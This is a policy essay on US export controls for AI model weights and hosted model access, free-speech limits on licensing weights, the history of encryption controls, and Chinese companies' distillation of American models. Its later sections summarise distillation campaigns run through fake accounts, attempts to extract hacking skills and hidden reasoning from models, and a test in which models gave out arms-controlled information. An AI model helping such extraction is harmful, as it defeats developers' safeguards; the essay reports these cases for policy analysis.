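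On 26 June another AI developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing new models only to a small group of trusted partners at first. Kahn argues that the United States was in effect running a licensing system for the strongest models while denying it, and that officials seemed to be making up the rules as they went along. The announcement supports Kahn's argument, since a company that has just watched a rival lose its products may not feel free to refuse a government request.

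### What was new about it

ECCN 4E091 was still in the regulations in June 2026, and the government could have started enforcing it. This would not have achieved the government's goal, because 4E091 restricted the weights file but not API access. The directive reversed BIS's 2025 plan, which was to protect the file so that people abroad could safely use the model. The directive also covered foreign employees, whom the 2025 rule had exempted.

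According to Mayer Brown, the directive was new in treating access to a hosted model as an export. It was also the first time Commerce had treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Under the statute, technology means information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. A manual for building a missile's guidance system, for example, is technology for that system. The letter did not say what item Fable or Mythos was necessary for.

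The letter's reach was also new. One of its two legal grounds was a provision that lets BIS require a licence when goods might go to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The letter used it to require licences for every foreign person, including Canadians and Danes. The other ground was a statutory power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It is disputed whether Congress ever gave Commerce power over remote access, and a bill to grant it, the Remote Access Security Act, was pending at the time. Mayer Brown also offers a narrower reading, in which BIS wanted to control the dangerous output of these two models and did not claim authority over AI models in general.

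A directive of this kind would not work on open weights, since no developer can switch off a published file. If anything, the directive made open models more attractive. Kahn reported that customers saw a risk in relying on American closed models for anything essential, especially in Europe, and that many more American companies were also talking about open models. The most capable open models at the time were Chinese. Kahn's report covers what companies were discussing, not how many switched, but it suggests that a control on closed models can also send customers to Chinese developers.

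### The November 2026 rule

BIS finally removed the Diffusion Rule with a new interim rule, released on 15 November 2026 and effective 19 November. According to Holland & Knight, this removed ECCN 4E091, along with the claim over weights produced abroad with American chips, the exception for allied companies and the worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips. BIS did not replace them with any new control on weights.

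The rule instead covers remote access to the chips that developers need to produce weights. A Chinese company that could not import advanced American chips could still rent time on them in a Malaysian data centre, for example. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions this way. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) The announcement also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it.

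An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre provides computing power above a set limit to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the BIS measure of a chip's power, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips from 2022. Even at full rated speed, those chips would need about four years to perform 10^26 operations. The limit is therefore far below what a company would need to train a leading model, and it will apply to many customers with smaller projects. BIS adds together the capacity of connected data centres, so companies cannot avoid the limit by splitting work among them. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt if the exporter reports them.

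WilmerHale writes that a data centre operator already providing "significant" computing power to such companies has 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. If an operator will not or cannot say who its customers are, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient or its parent company is headquartered in the United States.

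One passage comes close to regulating the transfer of models. Holland & Knight reports that the requirement can also apply when a data centre's customer is not Chinese but trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A literal reading of "providing" might include any developer that publishes weights, since Chinese companies can download them. BIS probably did not intend this, because the rule is aimed at disguised Chinese customers and would then cover most open-weight developers who rent foreign data centres. Those developers may still want to raise the issue with BIS before the comment period ends in January 2027.

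### What needs a licence in December 2026

Anyone in the United States may publish model weights without an export licence, regardless of how capable the model is or how much compute was used to train it. This was also true under the Diffusion Rule.

A company may also send the weights of a closed model abroad without the licence that 4E091 would have required, though it must still obey the general rules against supplying embargoed countries, weapons programmes and foreign military intelligence. The weights of the strongest closed models, which BIS in 2025 thought too dangerous to send to most of the world, therefore have less specific legal protection than the chips used to train them. Export rules also no longer specify how well developers must guard these weights.

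No general rule restricts foreigners' use of American models through an API. The November rule covers remote use of chips but not of models, so it did not turn the June directive into a regulation. Commerce could still send another company a similar letter at any time, though the courts have not settled whether it has the power to do so. The Remote Access Security Act has not become law. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the authority it now claims for chips.

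### The frontier AI bills

The next restriction on open weights may come from safety law instead of export law. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on the most advanced models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None has become law, but all three would create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models.

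Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. For open weights, that would be a licence to publish, which no American rule has ever required. With the power to block models, the government could order a closed model off the market after a problem appeared, but it could stop an open model only before release. Regulators would therefore have reason to examine open models more strictly, even if the law treated both kinds the same.

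Another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft. It would make developers liable for harm that their models do to third parties through unintended actions. A developer of open models might be liable for harm done by copies it cannot monitor, depending on how the final text treats models that others have modified. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so its effect on open releases would depend mostly on how readily the regulator used its power to block them.

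## Can export law reach weights that are published for everyone?

An American developer can post weights online without a licence because published information is not "subject to the EAR" (Export Administration Regulations). The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* counts unclassified technology or software as published once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting a file on a public website is enough, as is putting a document in an open library or handing out copies at an open conference. The usual checks on destination and buyer therefore do not apply.

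The test depends on how the developer released the file, not on what the file can do. Some open-weight releases fit the wording less well than others, because a developer arguably restricts further dissemination if its licence forbids passing the weights on or if it approves each downloader by hand. This makes little difference while no category of weights needs an export licence, but it could matter if BIS imposed that requirement again.

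### Rewriting the exclusion

BIS has already made two exceptions to the exclusion for published material. Under a rule dating from the 1990s, published encryption software stays under the EAR unless it meets certain conditions. Since 2020 the EAR have also covered files that are "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool to produce a firearm or its frame, even if they are freely available online. Weights are a close parallel, since they are also files that someone loads into a machine to make it do something. BIS could add a third exception for the weights of models above some level of capability or compute.

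It would also have to put weights back on the Commerce Control List, since it removed ECCN 4E091 in November. BIS could probably do both without Congress. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2026) reads the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as authorising controls on technologies with civilian and military uses, including commercial AI. The act also exempts BIS from the usual duty to invite public comments before making a rule and from most ordinary lawsuits over agency decisions, so a developer challenging the change would have to rely largely on the Constitution. Congress could remove any doubt about BIS's authority with a clause like the one in the ENFORCE Act, but it could not prevent a constitutional challenge.

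### How the government licensed encryption

The United States has tried to license software exports before. In the early 1990s the State Department controlled exports of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, under the same list as missiles and tanks. The Commerce Department took over most of these controls at the end of 1996. Companies could export weak encryption fairly freely, usually with keys of 40 bits (binary digits). A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 128-bit keys on sale to Americans were about 3 × 10^26 times harder to guess.

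Officials also had to decide what counts as exporting a file that nobody ships. Their broad definition, still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), included "causing the downloading" of controlled encryption software to places abroad, for example from a website. An American who put such code on an open site was therefore exporting it. BIS would need similar wording for weights.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him publish either the source code (the version that programmers write and read) or the academic paper describing it. Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that Bernstein sued and won, and that a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the decision in 1999.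 The panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. It expressly left open whether the same held for object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. It also objected to the licensing procedure, which gave officials almost unlimited discretion and had no firm deadlines or prompt court review.

The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. Before they ruled, the government agreed to let Bernstein post the paper and the code. The most famous decision holding that code is speech therefore has no legal force, although other courts have used its reasoning.

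Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case so that he could post encryption programs for a course. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But because code also does things, the court held that the government could restrict it under an intermediate test, which requires that the rule serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restrict no more speech than it needs to. Strict scrutiny is harder to meet, because the government needs a compelling interest and must use the narrowest means. A year later the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it. The cases that are still good law don't go as far as Gomes, who writes that courts have consistently held code to be protected speech,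 so that a restraint on publishing it faces strict scrutiny.

In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies sell most mass-market encryption abroad after a single review, and let people post source code if they notified the government. It loosened the rules again that October. Its stated reasons were to "promote electronic commerce, support law enforcement and national security and protect privacy" (Federal Register, 2000). The Bernstein case probably added to the pressure, but American companies were also tired of losing foreign sales.

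### What the encryption controls achieved

Determined people got around the export controls on encryption. PGP, a program that let ordinary people encrypt their email, spread abroad soon after the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released it in 1991. The controls did not cover printed books, so in 1997 supporters printed the source code of a newer version, shipped the books to Europe and scanned them into a computer there. Foreign cryptographers also did good work of their own, and two Belgians designed the cipher that the US government chose as its standard in October 2000.

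The controls had more effect on the products that most people used. Netscape distributed a version of its browser abroad with 40-bit keys, so many foreigners had weak protection for years without having chosen it. In 1995 a French researcher broke the encryption of one such session in eight days, using computers at his institute. American intelligence agencies presumably found foreign traffic easier to read, though the public record doesn't show how much they gained. Many browsers and websites still supported export-grade keys after the policy ended, and in 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick them into using those keys, which put Americans at risk too.

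So the controls delayed strong encryption for ordinary foreign customers but did much less to stop governments or skilled amateurs. If controls on weights have the same effect, they will inconvenience ordinary users abroad and barely hinder the Chinese army.

### Where weights differ from encryption code

Some of that prediction also applies to published weights. A single copy abroad is enough to defeat the control, nobody can recall that copy, and foreign developers can make their own version.

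Recreating a frontier model's weights costs far more than recreating Bernstein's encryption program. A competent programmer who had read Bernstein's paper could write the program in a few days, so a control on the code without one on the paper was nearly pointless. Someone who reads a paper describing a frontier model would still have to pay to train it. A control on weights therefore withholds something that most of the world cannot rebuild, and it needs to bind only a handful of developers. However, several of those developers are Chinese, and distillation makes it cheaper for others to build their own models.

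Weights also express much less to a reader than source code does. Rozenshtein compares the source code of a toy model, which anyone who knows a little Python can follow, with the model's weights, a list of numbers that even an expert cannot interpret without running the model or analysing it by computer. On this view, weights resemble object code, which courts have avoided treating as speech. Rozenshtein also cites the law professor Orin Kerr, who pointed out that handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that this doesn't make the lock speech. One objection is that raw scientific data is just as unreadable, yet the First Amendment probably protects it. Rozenshtein answers that people mainly use weights to make a computer do something, and only rarely as a description of the world.

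Misuse of a strong model may also do more damage than misuse of encryption. Encryption mostly protects its users, although ransomware gangs later used it as a weapon, and the government feared losing its ability to listen in. A strong model could find unknown flaws in a hospital's software or help someone make a pathogen. Under the intermediate test, a graver danger would strengthen the government's case, but the government would still have to show that a restriction does some good. That becomes difficult if anyone can download an equally dangerous model from a Chinese company. A court might then have to judge the first premise of the disadvantage argument, that hostile states will get a comparable model anyway.

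### Whether a licence to publish needs free-speech safeguards

Legal scholars disagree about whether the First Amendment protects model weights, and no court has settled the question. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that it likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Barthold's *AI + 1A* (2026) argues that it protects what models produce, because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source and because developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and design guardrails. An essay in Lawfare goes further, arguing that language models are themselves a form of "pure speech", which would bring strict scrutiny, though it grants that this is contestable. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, also in Lawfare, counters that a chatbot's opinion about the best Beatle may be one that neither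 the user nor anyone at the developer holds, so it is hardly a message from one person to another.

Even if Barthold is right about outputs, a right to use a model is different from a right to receive its weights. Rozenshtein accepts that a limit on weights could violate users' rights if it kept them from using the model, just as the government could not ban a video game by banning its object code. But most people use models in the cloud and never need the weights. This argument works well for ChatGPT but is weaker for an open model that no American company hosts, or for a user who cannot send data to someone else's servers.

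Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any scheme for licensing them should have First Amendment protections regardless. The Supreme Court set out some of those protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time, must go to court to enforce a refusal, and must bear the burden of proof there. The court must then decide promptly. Other cases require clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse applicants just because they dislike them.

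Under a scheme of this kind for weights, Congress might define the dangerous capabilities and the tests for them. A developer would submit a model, and the agency would have, say, 60 days to test it. To forbid publication, the agency would have to persuade a judge that the model fails the tests. If it did nothing in that time, the developer could publish. The June directive to Anthropic had none of these features.

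The best argument against Vagle is that publication is irreversible. If an agency misses the deadline for blocking a model that can design pathogens, nobody can withdraw the model, and the harm could be far worse than when a film censor misses a deadline and the public sees a bad film. Evaluators may also need more time than a court would allow, and some of their evidence will be classified. Ordinary export licensing gives applicants none of these procedural rights, and anyone who agrees with Rozenshtein that weights are closer to a machine part than a pamphlet will see no reason to make an exception. Defenders of free speech worry instead that good procedures would make a censorship scheme respectable.

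Vagle's position still looks like the better one for a government that wants a licensing scheme to last. If Congress passed a scheme without safeguards and a court later found that weights are speech, the scheme could collapse, and developers could publish the dozens of models that had been waiting for approval. Agencies could partly solve the timing problem by starting tests while a developer is still finishing a model. The burden of proof is a harder problem, because a government that must prove danger will sometimes fail to prove a real one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the worst model could do.

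### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The June directive raised a separate legal question, because Anthropic had not published Fable's weights. That month's Harvard Law Review blog essay, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, asks whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends a prompt and gets an answer. Under the EAR, an export to a foreigner inside the United States requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not one. Someone using Fable never sees its weights, architecture or source code, so the essay calls it a considerable stretch to treat the exchange as a release of the model.

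Commerce could answer that distillation turns access to a model into a transfer of its abilities. The essay's counterargument is that the EAR exclude ordinary software's object code from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The comparison is fair but not decisive, because distillation is probably easier than reconstructing a large program, and a rule about foreigners inside the country does not settle what counts as an export abroad.

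Another theory applies export law to a model's answers. If a model tells a user how to build a controlled radar part, the answer may be controlled technology. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test in which the Law Reform Institute put plain questions to models from four leading American developers. Every model produced information that would probably fall under US arms-export rules in at least one category of weapon, though nobody built anything to check the answers. The article argues that the developer would be the exporter, even if the user had tricked the model. The exclusion for published information would not always apply, since a model can combine public facts into something new, and an answer to one person is not a publication.

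Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks this theory could arguably cover dangerous outputs, and that a ban on all foreign access would then depend on whether Anthropic's filters work. Harvard Law Review objects that the directive named two whole models and no particular outputs. Rozenshtein also notes that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 because it thought existing law fell short. That is some evidence against Commerce's position, but legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power an agency already has. The Chinese government's draft rules are similarly unclear about what counts as exporting a model, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

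The outcome of this dispute would have little effect on open weights. When someone in Lyon downloads a model and asks it about radar, a computer in Lyon produces the answer. Only the file leaves the United States, and the exclusion for published material covers it.

### Where a control could still work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". A good chokepoint would have to work even though copies of many strong models are already abroad and some of the strongest models are first released there. For example, Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, recounts that Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and no American official had any say in the release.

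One option is to review models before publication. The government's voluntary review of new models apparently excludes open weights, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Even a review that included them would not affect earlier releases, and it would reach a Chinese developer only if that developer wanted something from the United States. BIS could also revive its claim over foreign weights trained on American chips, which it dropped in November, but enforcing that claim against engineers in Beijing would be difficult.

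The United States can affect a foreign model before it exists only by controlling chips. The November rule on remote access to chips is one such control. It does nothing about weights that people have already downloaded, except that it may limit who can run thousands of copies at once, since that also takes many chips.

Export law could also restrict access to closed models, which a Chinese laboratory may need for distillation. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies providing access are often best placed to detect and stop abuse, and calls for abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims. A cloud company that hosts an open model can also detect and stop abuse, but nobody can do so for a copy that someone runs at home. Cutting off access also has a drawback. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the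 Foundations* that, within days of the June directive, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, Rio de Janeiro's city government published another built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". They see all three as responses to Washington, but strong models take more than a few days to train, so the directive explains the advertising better than it explains the models.

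After weights are published, Commerce could try to make American websites such as Hugging Face take them down. This would inconvenience casual users, but copies would survive on foreign sites and file-sharing networks, where Chinese developers could also post new models. Controlling modified versions is slightly more promising. If an American company fine-tunes Kimi K3 on secret missile data and keeps the result private, the new version is unpublished, and the EAR can still cover it. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* warns that how a company interacts with a Chinese model can also create a risk of breaking export rules. For instance, an engineer who pastes controlled drawings into a chatbot hosted in China has sent them to China.

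### What a ban would involve

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on.

A ban on publishing American weights would raise the First Amendment questions above, but officials would at least know whom to regulate. A ban on using foreign weights would need a different law, because export rules govern what leaves the country. One candidate is a 2019 executive order on foreign threats to American information technology. Harvard Law Review described it as a poor fit for the June directive because it concerns imports, but that would make it a better fit for Chinese models. However, the order rests on an emergency-powers statute that forbids the president to restrict "informational materials",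 which might include weights. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that limit when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Congress passed a separate statute against the app in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. A ban on Chinese weights might well need its own statute too. It would be easy to enforce against cloud companies and large employers, but close to impossible to enforce against individuals who keep the weights on their own hard drives.

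A ban on publishing weights would hurt allies most by reducing their digital sovereignty. National Law Review reports that at the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned about an America that "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". The United States cannot cut off access to published weights that allies have already downloaded. Allies would keep those copies under a ban, but the copies would fall further behind each year, and newer open models would come from other countries.

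## Do authoritarian states ignore licences and intellectual property rules?

Opponents of limits on open models often argue that China does not respect licences or intellectual property anyway. The claim combines four practices: using an open model in ways its licence forbids, distilling a closed model against its developer's terms, stealing weights, and training on copyrighted work without permission.

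American companies and agencies have described a great deal of unauthorised distillation, but nobody seems to have publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a leading model. Most of the evidence also concerns Chinese companies and research institutes, which do not always act for the Chinese state.

### Llama and the Chinese military

In *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported the best-known breach of an open model's licence. Six Chinese researchers had fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama to answer military questions. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers called the model ChatBIT and meant it to process intelligence and support operational decisions. They hoped to use it later for strategic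 planning, simulated training and command.

Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said that any use by the PLA was unauthorised. But Meta could not stop the researchers, who had their own copy of the model. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, concluded that such bans are hard to enforce once a model is public. Two researchers at AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker, also described using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics from the air.

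The breach is well established because the researchers wrote about it themselves, but the military benefit is uncertain. The ChatBIT team did not say whether the army had put the model into service, or how they had measured its performance. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called ChatBIT's 100,000 military dialogue records "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens (word fragments) used to train most models. The comparison is a little unfair, because those trillions go into the base model, which Meta had already trained. Still, a 13-billion-parameter model from 2023 would have given poor military advice.

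On 4 November 2024, three days after the report, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Until then, its ban on such use had kept law-abiding American contractors away from a model that PLA researchers were already using. This is one of the clearest examples of the disadvantage argument, though the ban was part of a private company's licence and the company could drop it at any time.

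The PLA now has less reason to break an American licence, because DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which does not ban military use. In 2025 PLA procurement notices began to mention DeepSeek, and the state arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that ran on its models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user, probably affiliated with the PLA, who asked Moonshot's Kimi to judge whether one person was behaving abnormally, using data from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu. Engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese city's police used DeepSeek. The user and the engineers both worked through the companies' online services, so neither case is an example of breaking an open licence.

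### Distilling closed models

Anthropic could see those requests because, by its account, Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded them to Claude and kept the answers as training data. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. It first complained in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fake accounts, often with the help of resellers. It said it had identified each company with high confidence from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

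OpenAI had made a similar complaint eleven days earlier in a memo to a House committee, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, according to TechInformed. None of the three companies Anthropic named had responded publicly when TechInformed covered Anthropic's accusation.

Anthropic's September report covers seven Chinese companies and gives these counts for five of them. It gives none for SenseTime, which bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, or for MiniMax's later activity.

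| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
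| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

The periods differ, so the table is no guide to which company distilled most intensively.

In a memo of 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation, according to AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Kratsios said the resulting products appear comparable on select benchmarks, which is a weaker claim than saying they are as good. The day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would require a public list of the companies responsible and let the president sanction them.

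Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) argues for sanctions but concedes that the public debate at the time rested on disclosures by companies that said they were victims, and that the record did not show how much any Chinese laboratory depended on distillation.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, published on 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI named six firms. They called distillation the core of those firms' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

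Some details in the agencies' advisory are odd. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but their list of those models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. Most of the other models on the list came out after DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025, so they can only have helped with updates. The agencies also write that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Two days later, Anthropic reported only one distillation case involving Fable, an attempt that Zhipu made and abandoned. The agencies may know things that Anthropic does not. They probably relied on the companies' data for much of the rest of the advisory, so it is only partly independent confirmation.

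Even with these problems, the evidence that Chinese companies distilled American models without permission is strong. Anthropic's figures are specific, OpenAI and the US government have made similar accusations, and Anthropic and OpenAI would take a considerable risk by inventing them. The evidence that the Chinese government directed any of the distillation is weak, since the agencies claim only that it probably knew.

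It is also unclear whether distillation is theft of intellectual property. Fortune (2026) described the February accusations as part of a debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Opening accounts with stolen credit cards is fraud under almost any law. But US copyright doesn't cover text that a machine writes without a human author, so a complaint about the use of Claude's answers has to rest on contract or perhaps trade secrets. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, Anthropic wants Congress to declare industrial-scale distillation illegal, which suggests the company doesn't think existing law is clear enough.

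### China's replies

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the April accusations "utterly groundless", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). The government gave a fuller answer after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the United States could sanction Chinese AI companies found guilty of stealing intellectual property through distillation.

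On 27 July China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) replied that the accusation had no basis in fact or law. It said that the Chinese models had come out very close to the leading American ones, and that some were already at the forefront. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and accused Washington of double standards.

Release dates prove little, because a developer can add distilled data in the last stages of training, and MiniMax needed only a day to redirect its questions to a new model. The strength of Chinese models is also consistent with either account. The ministry named no American company that had distilled Chinese models, but such distillation is quite plausible, since anyone can download them. Reuters reports that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. But Moonshot published Kimi for others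 to build on, so this is a poor parallel to the use of thousands of fake accounts. Fudan University (2026) published a different criticism, that the Kratsios memo aims to keep access to AI aligned with American interests. That may be true, but the memo's motives don't show whether its accusation is correct.

Washington had taken no punitive action by November, according to Reuters. One reason for caution is that sanctions would also affect American firms with products built on Chinese open models. Reuters found in September that a federal website also ran on an open Alibaba model, although the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

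### What changes a company's behaviour

At least one large Chinese company, TikTok's creator ByteDance, has renounced distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven recounts that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told its AI laboratory to distil only the company's own models. The Information, an American outlet, reported that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost gave another reason, paraphrasing Zhang as saying that distillation could at best keep closing the gap with Claude and would make it hard to overtake. Neither motive is respect for American intellectual property, but if The Information is right, a company with a lot to lose abroad will obey a rule that it might otherwise ignore.

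Technical barriers seem to work too. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) gives early evidence that new defences cut the data distillers harvested by 90 to 99%. Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that the company banned tens of thousands of accounts and reported a false-positive rate below 0.1%. In an internal test described in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, simulated attackers recovered hidden reasoning from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards 54.0% of the time, and from GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards 0.2% of the time.

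These are the companies' own numbers, and Anthropic can count only the harvesting it detects. When Fable's safeguards spoiled Zhipu's attempt to learn hacking skills from it, Zhipu's employees switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they thought those were less protected. Since distillers can switch models, the defences need to cover most of the strong closed models at once. They cannot protect open models, which a laboratory can distil in private.

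### Stealing weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, is the best-known study of how to prevent the theft of weights. It lists 38 ways to attack a company that holds valuable weights, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware, and defines five levels of security. The lowest could stop amateurs, and the highest could withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. According to the study, no company could yet reach the highest level, and doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. The study supports Zuckerberg's view that a determined state could steal weights, but it does not show that any state has done so.

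The publicly known leaks of model weights were not the work of governments. Meta gave the first Llama to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on an internet forum. (Pomfret and Pang say ChatBIT was built on Llama 2 but give the first Llama's release date, so the military researchers may have used a leaked copy.) In January 2024 a version of a model by the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral said a customer's employee had leaked it.

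The closest case involving China is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while planning a business in China. The files were not model weights, but in convicting him of espionage the jury accepted that he intended to benefit the Chinese government.

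The lack of public cases of weight theft is weak evidence that none has happened, since a victim may not notice the theft or may prefer not to mention it. The Chinese laboratories that ran the distillation campaigns probably did not have Claude's weights, because with them they could have generated all the training data they wanted without opening thousands of fake accounts. This is only a small clue, since a laboratory short of chips might still prefer to use Anthropic's computers, and an intelligence service might not share weights it had stolen.

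### Training on copyrighted work

Some evidence supports OpenAI's 2025 warning that China would probably ignore foreign copyright. DeepSeek's researchers wrote in a 2024 paper on one of the company's models that they had used about 860,000 English and 180,000 Chinese e-books from Anna's Archive, a site that collects pirated books.

American companies have done much the same. Anthropic downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries and in 2025 agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle their lawsuit. The judge had ruled that training on the books was legal as fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Meta also downloaded pirated books, and a different judge ruled in its favour on training with them. Using pirated books therefore doesn't distinguish authoritarian countries from democracies. The authors could make Anthropic pay because they could sue it in San Francisco.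 An American novelist would find it much harder to make DeepSeek pay, though since August 2023 Chinese regulations have required developers of public AI services to respect intellectual property in training.

### Where China enforces the rules

Chinese courts have enforced open-source licences. In 2021 a Shenzhen court ruled for a software company against the makers of a phone app that used its code. The code was under the GNU General Public License, which requires anyone who distributes a program built on such code to publish the source of the whole program. The app's makers had not done so. The court treated the licence as a binding contract and awarded the company 500,000 yuan, about $77,000.

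Chinese law can also protect model weights. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a judgment for Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese version of TikTok, against the maker of a rival camera app. The court found that the rival had competed unfairly by using the structure and parameters of a model Douyin had trained to turn people into comic-book characters.

ChinaTalk quotes President Xi Jinping as saying in 2020 that "Intellectual property protection weighs on national security" because China needs it to safeguard technologies it has developed itself. ChinaTalk interprets several of the controls China proposed in October 2026, including the one on its strongest AI models, as mainly protecting Chinese intellectual property.

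None of this shows that China would protect Meta from the PLA. Both court cases were disputes between companies, and it is hard to imagine Meta suing the Academy of Military Science in Beijing over ChatBIT. States can also suspend the rules openly. In March 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia set compensation at zero for patent holders from "unfriendly" countries when the government lets someone use their patents without permission. It would be more accurate to say that authoritarian governments enforce intellectual property rules when it suits them, and that foreigners have little recourse when it doesn't.

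### What follows if they do ignore the rules

If the PLA would ignore any licence, a ban on military use in an open model's licence would not stop it from using the model for military purposes. This would be a reason not to release strong models, or at least not to treat licence terms as a safeguard. It would equally be a reason not to rely on other unenforced restrictions, such as terms of service without identity checks.

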